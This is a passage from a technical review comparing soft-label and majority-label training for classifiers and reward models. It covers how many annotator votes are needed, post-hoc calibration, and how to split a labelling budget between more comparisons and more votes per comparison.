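Training and testing on votes from the same 100 people might have favoured the soft labels, so Kohli also trained on votes from 80 annotators and tested on votes from the other 20. Soft labels still did better than the best smoothing, with a KL divergence of 0.171 versus 0.212 and a correlation of 0.577 versus 0.417. Both KL figures are nearly 0.04 higher than in the main experiment, which is about how much the noise floor should rise with 20 test votes instead of 100.

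### Ten votes or fifty

Kohli tested how many votes the training labels need by retraining the model on 3 to 100 votes sampled from those on each sentence pair. The percentages for KL divergence and uncertainty correlation show how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100 votes the model achieves with each number of votes. The fourth column measures the KL gain from the best smoothed model in the previous table instead of from majority labels.

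| Votes per pair | KL divergence | Gain over majority labels | Gain over best smoothing | Uncertainty correlation | Gain over majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 53% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 65% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 78% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 88% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 95% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

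Kohli concludes that KL divergence levels off at about ten votes, while ranking items by uncertainty takes 20 to 50 votes. The proposed reason is that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes are enough to estimate well, while entropy also depends on the rarer labels.

The fourth column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that much of the early gain in KL divergence comes from making an overconfident model less confident. Smoothing does this without extra votes. Measured from the smoothed model, KL divergence improves at almost the same pace as the uncertainty correlation. The recalculation combines two experiments with slightly different baselines, so the close match may be partly due to chance.

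A second dataset, DICES-990, also counts against the rare-label explanation. At least 58 people rated each of its 990 conversations as safe or unsafe. With only two labels, the share of one label determines the whole distribution. Three votes still achieved 90% of the KL gain but only 62% of the correlation gain.

The number of votes needed depends on what the model is for. One vote per item, or a few, may be enough if the model only needs the right level of confidence on average. If it has to identify which items divide people, Kohli's results support collecting at least 20 votes per item when the number of items is fixed.

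Adding imaginary votes to the real counts can reduce the number of real votes needed. With ten real votes, adding a third of a vote to each of the three labels lowered the KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, about the same as with 100 real votes. But with only three real votes, adding a whole vote to each label raised the divergence from 0.160 to 0.209. A developer would probably need more real votes in practice than this experiment suggests, because Kohli always used all 100 votes to decide when to stop training.

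### Adjusting a model after training

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*. They argue that adjusting the probabilities of a model trained on majority labels recovers most of the vote distribution, and that training on the distribution adds little.

In their main dataset, five crowdworkers rated each Instagram comment for the severity of cyberbullying. The researchers kept 9,553 comments that at least three workers considered cyberbullying and that had a single most popular severity level (mild, moderate or severe). All five workers agreed on only 4.1% of these comments. The researchers measured each model's squared error against the vote shares, summed over the three levels, and started from a model trained on majority labels.

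| Step | Squared error | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-trained model | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Fuller adjustment fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| The same adjustment fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on vote shares as well | 0.137 | 70% |
| Estimated noise floor | 0.069 | 100% |

The temperature is one number that divides all of the model's raw scores. The fuller adjustment has 12 parameters and recombines the logarithms of the three predicted probabilities. Fitting this adjustment to one vote per comment worked as well as fitting it to all five. Training on vote shares without adjustment gave an error of 0.155, which was worse than adjusting the model trained on majority labels.

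The noise floor in the table is probably too low. Bisharat and colleagues calculated it from the observed shares and divided by five instead of four, so the correct figure is nearer 0.086. That would raise the shares in the last two steps to about 72% and 76% without changing their order.

The pattern held less well on other datasets. On EPIC, a dataset of ironic and sincere texts, calibrating with a temperature alone achieved 63% of the possible improvement, and training on vote shares raised this to 67%. On ConvAbuse, which has five levels of abuse, the figures were 27% and 32%. Calibration provided most of the improvement that any method achieved on ConvAbuse, but no method achieved most of the possible improvement.

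EPIC also records whether annotators are men or women, and the two groups' majorities disagree on 26% of its items. Training on vote shares slightly improved the fit to both groups compared with calibration alone. Women's votes remained harder to predict than men's, and the gap stayed the same because the model gives one distribution per item for both groups.

### What the two studies agree on

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of metric. Calibration makes an overconfident model less confident, which greatly improves both squared error and KL divergence. Kohli's results also depend on the metric. The best combination of smoothing and temperature reached a KL divergence of 0.161, about two thirds of the way from the majority-trained model's 0.226 to the 0.127 of a soft-label model with its own temperature. But the uncertainty correlation barely moved, at 0.494 compared with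 0.654 for soft labels.

For a reward model, it is easy to see why calibration can't do more. Swapping A and B must turn a prediction of 0.7 into 0.3, so a straight-line adjustment of the margin can't add a constant. Only the temperature T remains:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)).

Dividing every margin by the same number, T, doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change which of two comparisons the model predicts more confidently. The developer should fit T to individual votes, because fitting it to majority labels would inflate the margins.

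In Bisharat and colleagues' data, calibration did little to help identify contested comments. For the distribution-trained model, the rank correlation between the model's confidence and annotators' disagreement rose only from 0.117 to 0.143 after calibration. Using the model's uncertainty to detect contested comments worked barely better than chance.

The metric doesn't fully explain why results differ, though. In Kohli's experiment, training on vote distributions raised the uncertainty correlation from 0.487 to 0.643. In Bisharat and colleagues' experiment, it made no difference compared with an ordinary model trained on majority labels, which scored 0.116.

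Noise in the test votes accounts for some of this. Kohli found that the entropy of three votes correlates at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, and the entropy of ten votes at 0.74. If five votes on the Instagram comments are similarly noisy, 0.117 would correspond to a true correlation between 0.16 and 0.27, which is still low. A shortage of training votes doesn't explain the difference, because Kohli's model reached 0.588 with five votes per pair. Disagreement about severity may depend more on who is judging than on the words of the comment, though neither study tests this. If so, no model could predict it well from the text.

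Bisharat and colleagues also report that their models did worst on comments where all five annotators agreed, and they attribute this to models trained on soft labels being too cautious. Chance explains part of this result. If there are two options and the true probability p* of a vote for one of them is 0.7, five votes will be unanimous 17% of the time, and a model that correctly predicts 0.7 will look badly underconfident in those cases.

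### More votes or more comparisons

Both studies measure how much extra votes help when the set of items is fixed. But a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between collecting more votes on each comparison and collecting more comparisons. According to Cheng and colleagues' theory for simple models, if the logistic rule is correct and the model trains on every vote, it makes no difference whether 10,000 votes go to 10,000 comparisons or to 1,000 comparisons with ten votes each.

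When the rule is wrong, repeated votes are worth less. With n comparisons and k votes on each, the variance of the model's estimate is proportional to

(b + v/k) / n,

where v reflects the randomness of individual votes and b the gap between the assumed rule and how annotators actually choose. More votes reduce only the v term. For a total of N = nk votes, the expression becomes (kb + v)/N, which is lowest at one vote per comparison. Training on majority labels also favours more comparisons, because the variance then falls only as 1/√k.

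| Method | Relative variance, 10,000 comparisons with 1 vote | Relative variance, 1,000 comparisons with 10 votes |
|---|---|---|
| All votes, correct rule | 1 | 1 |
| All votes, wrong rule | 1 | between 1 and 10 |
| Majority labels | 1 | roughly 3 |

These rates are for large samples. The figure for majority labels ignores constant factors and depends on how close the votes are. When nearly every comparison is close to an even split, majority labels lose very little compared with using all the votes, but they lose more as the comparisons become clearer.

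The theory assumes a model with few parameters relative to the number of comparisons. A large reward model can memorise single votes, and repeated votes on the same comparison guard against that. The case for collecting only a few votes on each of many comparisons is therefore weaker than it appears from the table.

Cheng and colleagues varied the votes per image but kept the number of images fixed, so their experiments don't settle whether a budget is better spent on more images or more votes per image. In one experiment, 39 people had labelled each of 108 photographs as one of two similar blue birds. Models trained on all the labels had lower classification and calibration errors than models trained on majority labels. The result was similar for 441 ambiguous images from CIFAR-10H, but the two methods hardly differed on the full dataset, where annotators were unanimous on more than 80%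 of images. Kohli mentions an earlier comparison between 10,000 sentence pairs with one label each and 1,000 with ten each, but regards how best to divide a budget as an open question.

On test data, averages such as log loss don't need repeated votes on the same comparison. If p* is 0.7 on every comparison, a model that predicts 0.7 beats one that predicts 0.6 by two standard errors in mean squared error after about 340 votes, however the developer distributes them across comparisons. But estimating the noise floor takes at least two votes per comparison, and checking whether the model recognises disagreement takes many more. On ChaosNLI, entropies estimated from 20 votes had a correlation of only 0.85 with those from 100. A reasonable plan is to spend most of the training budget on new comparisons and to collect 20 or more votes on each of a few hundred test comparisons.

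### What has and hasn't been tested on preferences

ChaosNLI, DICES-990, the Instagram comments, EPIC, ConvAbuse, the bird photographs and CIFAR-10H are all classification datasets. The metrics, the noise floor and the temperature argument also apply to reward models, because they follow from the mathematics of votes with two outcomes. The sizes of the effects may differ, because a classifier learns labels with a fixed meaning, such as "severe", while a reward model has to predict disagreement about two answers from the difference between their scores. Results on these datasets therefore don't show that ten votes are enough for a reward model, that calibration would recover two thirds of a preference distribution, or that soft preference labels would help a model recognise divisive comparisons.

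*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an early study of preferences, found that a DeBERTa reward model, then widely used, was less accurate when opinion was divided. The researchers tested it on 150 pairs of answers from six datasets. They had no large set of votes to compare it with, so they asked three annotators to guess how many people out of ten would prefer each answer and averaged the guesses. The correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates was 0.802 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.572 for prompts with several. The average absolute error was 0.163 for the first group and 0.263 for the second.

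Padmakumar and colleagues then tried to improve the model with synthetic votes. They asked Llama 3 70B to judge each training comparison ten times and converted the split into an offset c between 0 and 1, which is 0.4 for a seven-to-three vote and 1 for a unanimous one. The new loss is

−ln σ(score of winner − score of loser − c).

The offset requires a larger margin when the synthetic votes agree, but it doesn't make the model predict the vote share. If the training set contained all ten votes in the running example as separate rows with an offset of 0.4, the best prediction would be 0.74 instead of the vote share of 0.70.

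With the offset, the correlation on prompts with several correct answers rose from 0.572 to 0.626. The 95% interval around 0.572, based on 106 such pairs, runs from about 0.43 to 0.69, so the improvement could be small or absent. The gap between the two kinds of prompt is more convincing, although the correlations measure agreement with three people's guesses about a population, not with the population's votes.

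Two more recent experiments on preferences don't test how many votes each comparison needs. The 2026 comparison of soft and majority labels on four preference datasets gives some evidence on which labels to use, but it didn't vary the number of votes. *ResponseRank* varied the size of its training set by adding whole annotators at a time, always with one vote per comparison.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of annotators while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Annotators chose between recordings of simulated robots, and the researchers used these choices to train reward models, which they then used to train robots. As the pool grew from 10 to 100 annotators, robots trained with a single reward model performed worse. Results hardly changed for the paper's method, which combines four scoring components with weights that depend on the recording. It did about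 as well as the strongest single model with ten annotators, and led by 84.3 to 77.4 with 100, on the benchmark's average score for walking and running tasks.

This suggests that bringing in more people can make a single reward model worse at a task with a clear goal. But the benchmark measures how well the robot moves, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model represented the larger group's preferences less accurately. Yuan and colleagues' text and table list different winning methods for one of the maze tasks, which is a reason not to rely on small differences.

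The direct experiment would be easy to run on existing data. A developer could set aside some MultiPref comparisons for testing, then train one reward model on a single vote from each remaining comparison and another on all four votes from a quarter of them. Both models would be tested against the full vote shares of the comparisons set aside. Each would train on about 10,000 votes, so any difference would come from how the votes were spread across comparisons.
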